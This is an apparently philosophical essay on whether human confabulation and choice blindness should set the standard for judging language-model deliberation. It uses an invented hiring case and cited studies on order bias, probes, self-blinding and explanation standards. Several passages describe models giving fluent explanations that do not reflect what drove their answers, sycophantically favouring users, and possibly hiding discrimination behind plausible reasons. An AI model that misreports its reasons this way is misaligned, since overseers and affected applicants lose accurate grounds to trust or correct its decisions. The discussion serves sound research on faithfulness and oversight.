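# Human confabulation, choice blindness and early-decision findings as a standard for machine deliberation

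## What is being compared, and by what test

People deliberate when they weigh reasons for and against several actions and the weighing helps settle which one they take. For about fifty years, psychologists and neuroscientists have collected evidence that people understand this process less well than they think. People misreport why they chose, they sometimes defend options they never picked, and their brains show activity that precedes the moment they report deciding. Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models and find comparable failures. Anyone who concludes from these failures that the models do not really deliberate has to explain why comparable failures do not count against people.

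### A hiring decision

Suppose a firm has two applicants for one job. Candidate A has better qualifications, and candidate B has more experience. A hiring manager reads B's file and then A's, thinks them over and prefers B. When her director asks why, she cites B's experience. The firm also gives both files to a language model, with B's first. The model writes a page comparing the candidates, recommends B and cites B's experience.

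Then someone runs a control. With A's file on top, the model recommends A. The manager cannot read the files again as if for the first time, so the firm hands them to forty of her colleagues, half of them in each order, and nearly all prefer whichever candidate they read about first. The order of the files drove both choices, and neither explanation mentioned it. (In the manager's case the inference runs through her colleagues, which is the usual position with people.)

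The manager and the model in this example are invented, but real models have shown a similar bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models pairs of closely matched CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was more suitable, clearing each model's memory between requests. Over about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second. Rozado took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning from first principles, at least on this task. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and their bias was much weaker than the complete reversal in the invented case.

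### What deliberation is, and what it is not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry describes a person who deliberates as facing a set of alternatives, none yet performed, and asking which one the reasons best support. The answer is supposed to move the person to act, but someone may judge that they ought to get back to work and still read a mystery novel for another hour. The definition therefore requires only that the weighing *helps* to settle the matter.

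A reflex involves no alternatives and no weighing. Acting for a reason is different from both reflex and deliberation, and it is much more common than deliberation. A driver who brakes for a child has a good reason to brake but doesn't weigh any alternatives. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons, so if every act done for a reason required earlier deliberation, nobody could ever start.

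Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* credits the distinction between picking and choosing to the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent but take something anyway, such as one of two identical tins on a shelf. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent who has no reason left to prefer one option must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. This is not irrational. A manager with two equally good candidates may as well take the one whose file is on top, as long as she does not later claim that experience decided it.

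An order effect is therefore more serious if the files were unequal than if they were equal. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) distinguish the two cases in models by using the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At temperature zero a model gives its likeliest answer almost every time, so an answer that flips with the order might reflect either indifference or a real preference that the order has overridden. Their illustration gives option *a* a value of 5, option *b* a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first a bonus of 0.2. Without noise the first option always wins. With the random noise they assume, *b* wins 37.5% of the time when it comes second and 87.5% when it comes first, so it wins more than half the time across both orders, which reveals the model's preference. Yin and colleagues tested three small models on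 paint colours and found a significant preference underneath the order effect in eight of twelve sets of comparisons. They report similar results for résumés. In the hiring case, too, the files differ in ways that matter, and the order overrode the differences.

Explaining a choice afterwards is also different from deliberating. When the director questions the manager, she has already chosen, and he wants to know what in fact caused her choice. She might have deliberated well and still explain it badly. Psychologists use the term *confabulation* for sincerely giving a false or ungrounded reason for one's own choice. Nobody can establish sincerity in a language model, so for models the word covers only the behaviour of giving such a reason. Researchers who study models use a related term, *faithfulness*, for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer.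 The model's page about experience was fluent but unfaithful in this sense.

### What people get wrong about their own choices

People often give reasons that cannot have produced their choice. The standard example is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's stocking experiment. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that position strongly affected which stockings people preferred, but nobody mentioned position.

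*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another option. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave detailed, confident justifications for choices they had never made.

The *readiness potential* is a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain's motor areas, visible when researchers average many recordings made before self-initiated movements. Benjamin Libet found that it starts before the moment when people say they first felt the intention to move. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Yuan rejects this reading in *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*.

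### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then selects one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts, and this intermediate text is its *chain of thought*. *AdaptThink* (2025) gives the process formally. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the response, then

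P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The chain of thought and the answer are both part of y, separated by a special token that marks the end of the thinking. So the answer depends on the chain of thought and also directly on the prompt. In the hiring case, the network computes its recommendation from an input that includes both the page comparing A and B and the order of the files. The formula does not determine which of them affects the recommendation.

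Philosophers disagree about whether such text counts as reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is a subset of what people do when they reason, but grants that it falls short of the more substantial human kind. Whether the text contains any weighing that helps determine the answer is a narrower question, which experiments can partly address.

As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. They recorded the activations x just before the first token of reasoning, labelled each run by whether the model went on to call a tool, and fitted weights w so that σ(w·x),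 a number between 0 and 1, was one half or more when a tool call followed. If such a probe also succeeds on runs not used in the fitting, the activations carried information about the outcome before the model had written any reasoning.

A network does not always use the information that a researcher can read from its activations. *Steering* is a way to check whether it does. Esakkiraja and colleagues separately averaged the activations from runs with and without a tool call, took the difference v between the two averages, and added a multiple of v to the activations h in a new run: h′ = h + αv. If the behaviour changes, the direction v has some causal influence on it.

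A probe can predict a model's answer correctly without detecting a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on activations from just before a model named a candidate answer that it would later reject. From the same activations, a probe could identify the name about to appear 97% of the time but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. A probe that does well just before a model writes its answer may therefore be detecting the next few words. Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to predict than the next mention when they used another model, task and type of probe, so the first result is a reason for caution but does not hold in general.

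### Three tests

People who argue that models do not deliberate, or that people do not, tend to run together three questions that need separate evidence.

The **reasons test** checks whether the reasons an agent gives are the ones it acted on. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's version of the problem, which is how a reason must relate to an action to be the agent's own reason for it. Experience was a good reason to prefer B, but it wasn't why the manager preferred B if she would have preferred A given the same facts in another order. The test is to change the suspected cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the choice changes. Asking the agent what it would have done is a poor substitute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, once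 told a user's opinions, cannot faithfully simulate the decision they would have made without knowing them. They can find out by sending the question without that information to a fresh copy of themselves, which the manager cannot do.

The **recognition test** is whether an agent recognises its own choice. A tester could show the manager a form the following week that wrongly names A as her selection, and see whether she objects or starts explaining what was so good about A. A model's earlier answer is usually still in the text it is processing, so it may be able to catch the swap just by looking the answer up. Wu found that four of fifteen models accepted false reports of their choice significantly more often when their earlier answer was only a label, with no written reasoning to check the report against.

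The **weighing test** asks whether the weighing came before the decision and affected it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) distinguishes "think-then-act", in which the model writes its reasoning first and the decision depends on that text, from "decide-then-explain", in which the reasoning follows the decision and so cannot have influenced it. An ordinary chain of thought is laid out as think-then-act, but it may still work like decide-then-explain if the activations had already fixed the answer when the writing began. Some evidence points to later decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that, for one model, a probe could predict the decision no better than the text alone allowed until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but almost perfectly by the end. The paper also warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from what the model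 has just written.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A manager who really did prefer B for the experience passes the reasons test, but she fails the recognition test if a clerk mixes up the forms and she then defends A as her choice. An experienced manager who rejects an application at a glance because the applicant lacks a required licence can give the true reason and will recognise the decision as hers, but she has not weighed anything.

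Models can also stay consistent with a choice when their stated reasons did not cause it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers let a model make a choice at random and placed that choice in the later conversation. The model's subsequent preference matched the choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations matched it too. This consistency is nearly perfect, but it is no evidence that the stated reason caused the choice, which came from a random draw.

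Longer deliberation does not guarantee true reasons either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate, as models wrote different amounts of reasoning. No model's bias reliably declined with longer reasoning, and anchoring persisted at the greatest length observed. So the model in the hiring case might write ten pages instead of one, and the order of the files might still affect its decision just as much.

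Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a related gap between action and explanation in two engineering tasks. Models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations by 31 percentage points in one task, and less often by 30 points in the other. The explanations were about why an action works, not why the model chose it, so they are relevant to the reasons test only by analogy. But Chacón Sartori's remedy also applies here. An explanation should be coherent and correct, and it should also have a "basing relation" to the action, meaning that it actually guides the action.

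### The puzzle

Three claims, each plausible alone, cannot all be true:

1. An agent deliberates over a choice only if it passes the reasons, recognition and weighing tests on that choice.
2. People often fail at least one of these tests, even on choices they took themselves to be thinking over.
3. On those occasions people were deliberating all the same.

One quick response is to narrow claim 2. Yuan argues that confabulation shows only that much of our behaviour is not deliberate choice, and that it does not count against reflective choice. This works if the failures are limited to cases like choosing stockings or moving a wrist. That is a question of fact, and the hiring case is based on the assumption that they are not.

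Four views accept the puzzle as stated. The equal-standard view qualifies claim 1 by lowering the pass mark to what we accept from people, and holds machines to the same mark. The stricter-standard view drops claim 1 for people but still requires machines to pass the tests, on the ground that there are good reasons to ask of machines what we do not ask of each other. The sceptical view keeps claims 1 and 2 and gives up claim 3, so that neither people nor machines deliberate as they appear to. The conduct-based view gives up claim 1 altogether, because it judges deliberation by how an agent responds to reasons over time and not by the accuracy of its self-reports.

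## The case for holding machines to no higher standard than people

The best-known argument for the equal-standard view came out of a dispute about decisions such as bail, parole and loans, before language models could write a page comparing two job applicants. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee said this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) objected to such demands, arguing that judges and loan officers have never provided explanations of this kind.

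They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and do not oppose transparency. They dispute only what the explanation should contain.

### The double-standard argument

The argument has four premises:

1. When people explain a decision, they give reasons for it. They do not describe the process in their heads that produced it, and they mostly cannot.
2. We accept explanations of this kind from people, including officials whose decisions matter a great deal.
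3. Automated systems can give explanations of the same kind, or engineers can make them do so.
4. How much explanation we demand should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides.

So a machine that explains its decisions as well as a person in the same job explains them well enough, and asking it for more is a double standard.

Premise 1 depends on the difference between what people can and cannot state about their decisions. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to have children will usually explain the decision in a few sentences and name the factor that counted most. A judge passing sentence can say how much weight she gave to each factor the law lists, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Hunches and first impressions also influence decisions without appearing in the explanation. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker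 is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one, and they cite a review which found that prejudicial press coverage affects judges and jurors similarly. The remark about loans is one person's opinion, and the review covers a single kind of influence. But premise 1 does not depend on how often people get their reasons wrong, because even a judge whose stated reasons are all true has not described how her brain reached the decision.

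As for premise 2, appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, even though the judge may be unable to say much about how she formed it. Zerilli and colleagues see accepting such reasons as more than leniency, because people want an explanation so that they can see whether a decision was fair and contest it if it wasn't, and a longer or more technical one may serve them worse. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, similarly argues that if a public agency keeps to the existing human standard when software supports its decisions, it remains fully responsible for them and people can question it in ordinary language. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* adds that we ask people to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation.

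Premise 4 makes the standard depend on the decision. Parole needs closer scrutiny than a film recommendation, whether a person or a machine decides. Zerilli and colleagues would certify both human and machine parole deciders in advance and then check their results regularly, whereas certification alone might be enough for a recommender system. But they accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there is little reason to adopt machines that do no better than we do.

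### Reasons and mechanisms

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as the same kind of explanation. Suppose the hiring manager tells her director, "B has done this job for six years and can start without training." This is a reason-level explanation, which refers to what she believed and wanted and makes her choice look sensible. A mechanism-level explanation would describe how activity in her brain, or activations in the network, led from two files to a preference for B. Even if someone could write this description, the director could not use it.

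Zerilli and colleagues take their version of this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" for explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses facts about how a thing's parts work together, and the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's moves far more easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its circuits. The intentional stance requires only that we treat the computer *as if* it had beliefs. Zerilli and colleagues take no position on whether beliefs are real, even in people.

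Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar case for language models. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it produces a justification by the same next-token prediction that produced the answer, which is now part of its input. Choi argues that critics who conclude that the model cannot explain itself confuse explaining an answer with tracing the mechanism behind it. People who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. A person who replies doesn't report neural activity either, and has no better access to the workings of the brain than the model has to its own computation. Choi applies the same argument to reasoning models, which have the same architecture as other language models and differ only in their training.

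Choi offers no experiment for the human half of this comparison. A larger problem is that Choi counts a justification as correct if it is consistent with the structure of its subject. "B has more experience, and the job needs it" could pass that test even if experience had nothing to do with the choice, and in the hiring case the same explanation failed the reasons test. Choi is right that giving reasons differs from reporting a mechanism, but the reasons can still be the wrong ones.

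Zerilli and colleagues have a stronger argument here, because the explanations they propose need not come from the machine's own account of itself. They borrow four styles of explanation from earlier research, illustrated with car insurance. An insurer can tell a driver how strongly each factor counted, how people like her fared, what happened to a similar customer, or what would have changed the result. In the last style, the insurer might tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Engineers can work some of this out by varying the inputs and watching the output, without examining the inside of the network.

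In the hiring case, the same method could yield "If A's file had been on top, the model would have recommended A." This doesn't justify hiring anyone, but the director can understand it, and it reveals the order effect without anyone having to inspect the model's activations, provided somebody thinks to vary the order. Asking for the real cause of a decision therefore doesn't always mean asking for a mechanism, so the equal-standard view can accept the first demand and refuse the second.

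Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, makes this requirement more explicit. He classes both humans and deep networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow from input to decision. He argues that an explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified if it is given in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, and tracks the system's behaviour. The manager's explanation has the right form but doesn't track her behaviour, since it implies that she would have preferred B in either order. The model's explanation fails in the same way. Zerilli proposes that a machine's explanations should predict its behaviour no worse than human explanations predict human behaviour. By that measure, the model's page about experience is as good as the manager's answer, so an equal standard can be very low when people do badly.

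Some purposes do require an explanation of the mechanism. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max 8 that killed 189 people. From the intentional stance, the plane's stability system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. That explanation leaves out what an engineer needs to know: the design relied heavily on a single sensor, and the sensor had failed. They also point out that some networks rely on features with no equivalent in ordinary language. An image classifier might detect dogs using an arithmetical combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to any belief a person could state. A language model will always produce a reason in ordinary words, but its fluency is no evidence that the reason matches what the network computed.

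When something has gone wrong, we also explain people's behavior by its causes rather than their reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh observe that if a neurological disorder makes a patient shout obscenities, we cite the disorder and do not look for the patient's reasons. Explanations that give reasons therefore help someone judge whether a decision was justified, but are much less useful to someone who has to fix whatever keeps producing bad decisions.

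### Human failure and human norms

One objection is that a standard is not wrong just because people fail to meet it. If every bookkeeper in a firm made mistakes in long division, the correct answers would still be the same. Likewise, the order of two files should not decide who gets a job, even though nearly all the manager's colleagues let it. Consistency by itself does not favour leniency either, because we could also treat people and machines alike by demanding more of both.

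Defenders of the equal standard can reply that the choice and the explanation are subject to different norms, and that they need to relax only the norm for the explanation. The firm can still insist that file order should not decide who gets hired, without requiring the manager to detect its influence by introspection. It can give the files to two managers in opposite orders and see whether they agree. Zerilli and colleagues suggest something comparable when they liken compulsory software updates to the continuing education that doctors and lawyers must undertake. If swapping the files also catches the bias in the model, the firm no more needs self-knowledge from the model than from the manager.

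This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody running the check. A firm that accepts sensible reasons from the manager and the model without checking them treats both equally, but too leniently.

### Which human?

A machine that does as well as people may be doing as well as a distracted shopper, a trained judge, or a careful person on a good day. These standards differ so much that critics of AI can make a machine look bad by choosing the highest one, and enthusiasts can do the opposite.

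Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, critics call deep networks data-hungry because AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on more than 100 million games against itself, whereas its human opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from many more examples than common sense suggests. He also argues that our minds would look like black boxes if we examined human decisions as critically as we examine a network's. Buckner deliberately leaves out language and concentrates on systems that classify images or play games, so applying his argument to a chatbot's explanations requires separate support.

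A defender of the equal standard can answer the objection by choosing the human comparison to fit the purpose. A firm deciding whether to let a model screen applicants should compare it with whoever would screen them otherwise, not with a better manager it can't hire. And given the evidence about judges and press coverage, no one can assume that trained people escape the problem.

The comparison has to cover the quality of the decisions as well as the explanations. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a research team that warns against holding inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to stricter transparency standards than the less accurate humans "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine's writer rightly stresses the words "more accurate". Anyone relying on this argument has to show that the algorithm is more accurate at the job it will do,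 and evidence that people are also opaque does not show that.

However, the person who now does the job may be the wrong comparison when the question is whether a machine deliberates. A shopper faced with near-identical stockings may have picked a pair without deliberating, so explaining its choices as badly as she does would not show that a model matches human deliberation. To show that machines deliberate, a defender needs human cases in which the person clearly deliberated and still failed one of the tests.

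### The same score with different mistakes

Suppose the manager and the model each let something irrelevant settle ten decisions in every hundred. The manager's decisions might turn on file order, a familiar surname or a smart suit, influences the firm knows about and can guard against. File order might affect the model's decisions too, but so might some quirk of formatting that no one would think to check. The firm therefore has more reason to worry about the model, even though the rates are the same.

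Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if AI is as transparent as people are, this doesn't settle whether both should meet the same standard, because what goes on in the opaque part may differ. Human opacity, he argues, is "stable, uniform across humans, and safe", having evolved slowly in similar environments, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. His extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. His more ordinary example is discrimination. He argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system may find new ways and hide them better, and its ability to offer plausible reasons will help it hide them.

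"Safe" is too generous a word for a process that Hill himself says will go on producing racism. The claim that people are uniform and machines are diverse also needs evidence for each kind of error. In Rozado's hiring experiment, nearly all the models had the same order bias, and it was one that people would recognise. But that is only one bias, and a tester has to know what to look for. Hill is right that an equal number of errors does not show an equal risk.

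But this need not defeat the equal-standard view. Hill says that if new kinds of human appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and perhaps as indifferent to human concerns, we should not entrust decisions to them either. He judges humans and machines alike by whether their hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. He concludes that machines should face a higher standard of transparency, but one could equally say that the same standard of safety applies to everyone and machines have to supply more evidence that they meet it. On that reading, Hill and Zerilli disagree mainly about how different current systems' errors are from human ones, which further testing could help to settle.

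### Trusting a decision and calling it deliberation

All of this concerns whether we may rely on a machine's decision. Whether the machine deliberated is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. A firm could score applicants with a simple formula that gives points for each qualification and each year of experience. Anyone could check the formula, and it might select good applicants, but few people would say that it deliberates. The firm should be slow to trust a conscientious trainee's choice, even if she deliberated over the same files all afternoon, because she might still choose badly.

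The double-standard argument directly supports equal treatment in matters of trust. On this argument, reason-level explanations are enough for the purposes we need explanations to serve, such as contesting a refusal or checking that a process was fair. Zerilli restricts his later paper to explanations meant to justify decisions. Similarly, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends trust in science that uses AI without requiring full transparency. (He also argues elsewhere that people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given, which would be a human advantage.) None of this requires the stated reasons to have produced the decision, as long as they allow someone to assess it.

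An agent deliberates only if its weighing of reasons helps settle what it does. An agent that weighed nothing may still give a useful explanation. Taking the intentional stance doesn't establish deliberation either, since it allows us to treat a chess computer as if it had reasons without claiming that it considered any. If people and models explain themselves equally badly, that removes one argument against machine deliberation but provides no evidence for it.

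Another problem with setting the pass mark at what people achieve is that an agent deliberates, or fails to, over a particular choice. Such a mark is easy to apply to trust, since a firm can compare how often the manager and the model go wrong over a hundred decisions, look at the kinds of mistake, and choose between them. But if the order of the files settled the manager's preference for B, her weighing of experience did not settle it, however good her record on the other ninety-nine decisions. The director can use a success rate to judge how far to rely on her or on the model in future, but he cannot use it to determine whether either of them deliberated about A and B.

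## The case for asking more of machines than of people

In the hiring case, the order of the files decided what the manager and the model each chose, and both cited B's experience as the reason. Supporters of a stricter standard for models think the director should still ask more of the model than of the manager. They point to what people do after giving a reason, to tests that work on a model but not on a person, and to the number of people one model's explanations can reach. Each of these is some reason to demand more of a model before trusting it, but much weaker support for concluding that a model that falls short has not deliberated.

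### Reasons that people live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often explain their choices wrongly. But he argues that these frequent mistakes don't show that human decisions are never more transparent than automated ones.

Peters's argument starts from a dispute about self-knowledge. On the usual view, a person who says "I think experience matters most" is reporting a state she detected in herself, either by introspection or by inference from her own behaviour. The philosopher Victoria McGeer and others think that the speaker often also commits herself to thinking and acting as someone with that belief would. She should then affirm that experience matters most when someone asks, and deny the opposite, and other people may criticise her if she doesn't. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*. Peters takes from McGeer the idea that people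 learn as they grow up to fit their words and actions to each other, because this makes it easier for others to coordinate with them. A person's statement about her own mind can therefore become more accurate after she makes it.

Leon de Bruin and Derek Strijbos apply this idea to confabulation, and Peters follows them. Someone who misses the swap in a choice-blindness experiment may make what she said true by acting in line with it later. Some follow-up experiments suggest that people do this.

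Suppose the manager says she rejected an applicant because he lacked relevant experience. The next day, with no new evidence, she hires someone who has even less. Her colleagues would accuse her of inconsistency, rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters thinks this reaction would be hard to explain if giving a reason committed her to nothing. He adds that such accusations are fairly rare, and infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. When the manager does so, her reason helps cause her next decision, even though it can't change what caused the first, and her explanation becomes a better guide to what she will do.

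The inference from rare criticism is the weakest step, because colleagues can criticise only the inconsistencies they see. Each of the manager's forty colleagues read the files in only one order and could give a respectable reason for the result, so order effects might be common in the office without anyone ever complaining.

The automated systems that Peters has in mind consist of two parts. An opaque model makes the decision, and a separate program explains it. One such program, LIME, makes small changes to the input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's behaviour around the case in question. The formula has no effect on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the program may cite age when the model actually uses ethnicity, and the explanation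 will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation could start deciding by age. (That would be little comfort to anyone she had already judged by ethnicity.)

Engineers have a reason to leave out this feedback. Peters grants, for the sake of argument, that opaque models are more accurate than simple ones. If this feedback made the model match the formula, the extra accuracy would disappear, and the firm might as well use the formula alone.

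Peters claims only that human explanations are *sometimes* more transparent, most plausibly in medicine and the courts, where professionals check one another's reasons. He allows that weakness of will can interfere, and he knew of no experiment that compared how well human and automated explanations predict later decisions. He also argues that an expert's hunches may come from earlier reasoning. A doctor may no longer be able to say why a pattern of symptoms worries her, although she learned to recognise it through years of conscious thought and correction. But Peters admits that people turn prejudices into habits in the same way.

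The best objection is that Peters's argument requires the part that explains to be separate from the part that decides. He was writing in 2022, before developers released reasoning models. In a reasoning model, one network writes both the reasons and the answer, so the reasons can influence what it writes next. Engineers also no longer have the same motive for keeping feedback out, since they train these models to write intermediate steps partly to improve the answers. For example, if the model writes that experience matters most for this job, that sentence will be in its input when it compares the next two candidates in the same conversation.

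Peters could reply that a model's feedback usually stops when the conversation does. Giving a reason doesn't alter the network's weights, the numbers that developers set by training it, so the firm's next request starts from the same point unless someone has saved the earlier reason and supplies it again. The manager carries her reason into next week's interviews, where colleagues may remind her of it. Her explanation therefore gives the director more to rely on than the model's does, at least until someone gives the model a record of its past reasons and finds that it keeps to them. But her commitment begins only when she explains herself, so although it may influence how she deliberates next week, it cannot show that she weighed B's experience before choosing B.

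### Checks that nobody can run on a person

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* opposes a double standard but concedes that any system that makes important decisions should be as transparent as it reasonably can be. Günther and Kasirzadeh build their defence of a double standard on this point. If engineers can make an algorithm more transparent than a person, they have a default reason to do so, and they often can because they have better access to the design of an algorithm than anyone has to the design of a brain. They can also change the algorithm far more easily, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide. The default reason can be outweighed, for instance if following it would keep a powerful but opaque algorithm out of a field where it might lead to a breakthrough.

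People also have a right to privacy. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention this only in a footnote, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an argument. Nobody may inspect a person's thoughts at will with brain recordings or a lie detector, but researchers may look inside a model.

It is less certain what they would learn by looking, since some networks rely on features with no equivalent in ordinary language. A researcher can print out every number in a network and still not understand why it selected B. Nobody can verify that an approximate translation by another program is faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that engineers must explain such networks by their design, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms are more transparent than people.

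Some of the most useful checks require no such understanding. For example, a tester can remove one fact from the input and run the model again. People who know a fact are bad at working out what they would have thought without it, even when they have an incentive to get it right. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* uses such a check to test whether language models have the same difficulty, and whether a model can overcome it by consulting a copy of itself.

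They used 65 scenarios in which a decision-maker must say yes or no about a person, for example to a loan or a promotion, and in which "yes" is always the favourable answer. Each scenario had eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, for a total of 520 prompts. A further version of each scenario left out both gender and race. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a larger commercial one, GPT-4.1. For each prompt they measured

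r = log(P(yes) / P(no)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that the model would answer yes. They then compared the full version of each scenario with its blind version. The distance |r_full − r_blind| measures how far the information about gender and race moved that particular decision.

The average distance was 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 4, and a shift of 3.85 by about 47, although an answer that was already almost certain could move that far without changing. The researchers then tried several instructions that might bring the models closer to their blind answers:

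| What the researchers asked the model to do | Qwen: average distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore gender and race | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what it would decide if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

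Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers, and asking them directly what they would have decided without the information moved them furthest. Some differences between groups shrank, but a model can treat groups more evenly and still give answers unlike those it would have given blind. It can also overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men, but it favoured women by a wider margin when the researchers asked what it would decide without knowing the applicant's gender or race.

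Next, the researchers gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The models used it in at most 35% of cases, depending on the instruction, and didn't always hide the right things. When told to ignore gender and race, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent. For the main test, the researchers therefore supplied a properly redacted prompt themselves and gave the model its copy's yes or no. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. This brought them closer to their blind answers than any other method had, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

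A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. Every prompt included both sides, and the researchers varied only their order and which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user. This bias shrank when they received a verdict from a copy that wasn't told which side was the user's, but GPT-4.1 still accepted that verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The researchers conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, but this goes beyond the evidence, because the user's side was still labelled in the model's input. The label could have biased the final answer in the same way as before, without any intention to flatter.

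Both models are now old, and newer ones may show larger or smaller effects. The method matters more than the numbers because it measures the effect of one fact on one decision. The firm needed forty colleagues to expose the manager's order effect, and their results showed only what people like her tend to do. The method also doesn't rely on a model's insight into itself. The researchers suggest that better models will still need it, because a more capable model trying to predict its own blind answer is also predicting a more capable model.

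Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, question whether transparency is the right goal. They argue that an algorithm serves the purposes of transparency better if it can help people understand why its decision is *correct*. For A and B, this would mean showing that B is the better candidate, which would matter a great deal to the applicants. But the model might have chosen her only because her file was on top, and a firm that never swaps the files won't find out until the model rejects a better candidate because of the order.

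So the firm should test its model, and it has little excuse not to when another run is so easy. But the firm's duty to test doesn't mean that the model must be testable, or must have passed a test, in order to deliberate. If a laboratory could copy the manager, have the copy read A's file first and see whom it chose, the director could reasonably ask for more evidence about her choices than he does now. But her thinking about A and B would be the same as it was before the laboratory opened. If the copy preferred A, that would count against her having deliberated, just as a changed answer counts against the model. The director would be applying the same standard to the manager and the model, though at present he has better evidence about the model.

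### Explanations that mislead many people at once

When a doctor prescribes flu medication and cites the patient's sneezing and headache, the patient usually accepts the explanation. Peters thinks this is partly because the patient expects the doctor to keep acting in line with those reasons. Patients are likely to expect the same, without good grounds, of an AI system that gives the same explanation. People may therefore trust a system too much because it explains itself as a human would.

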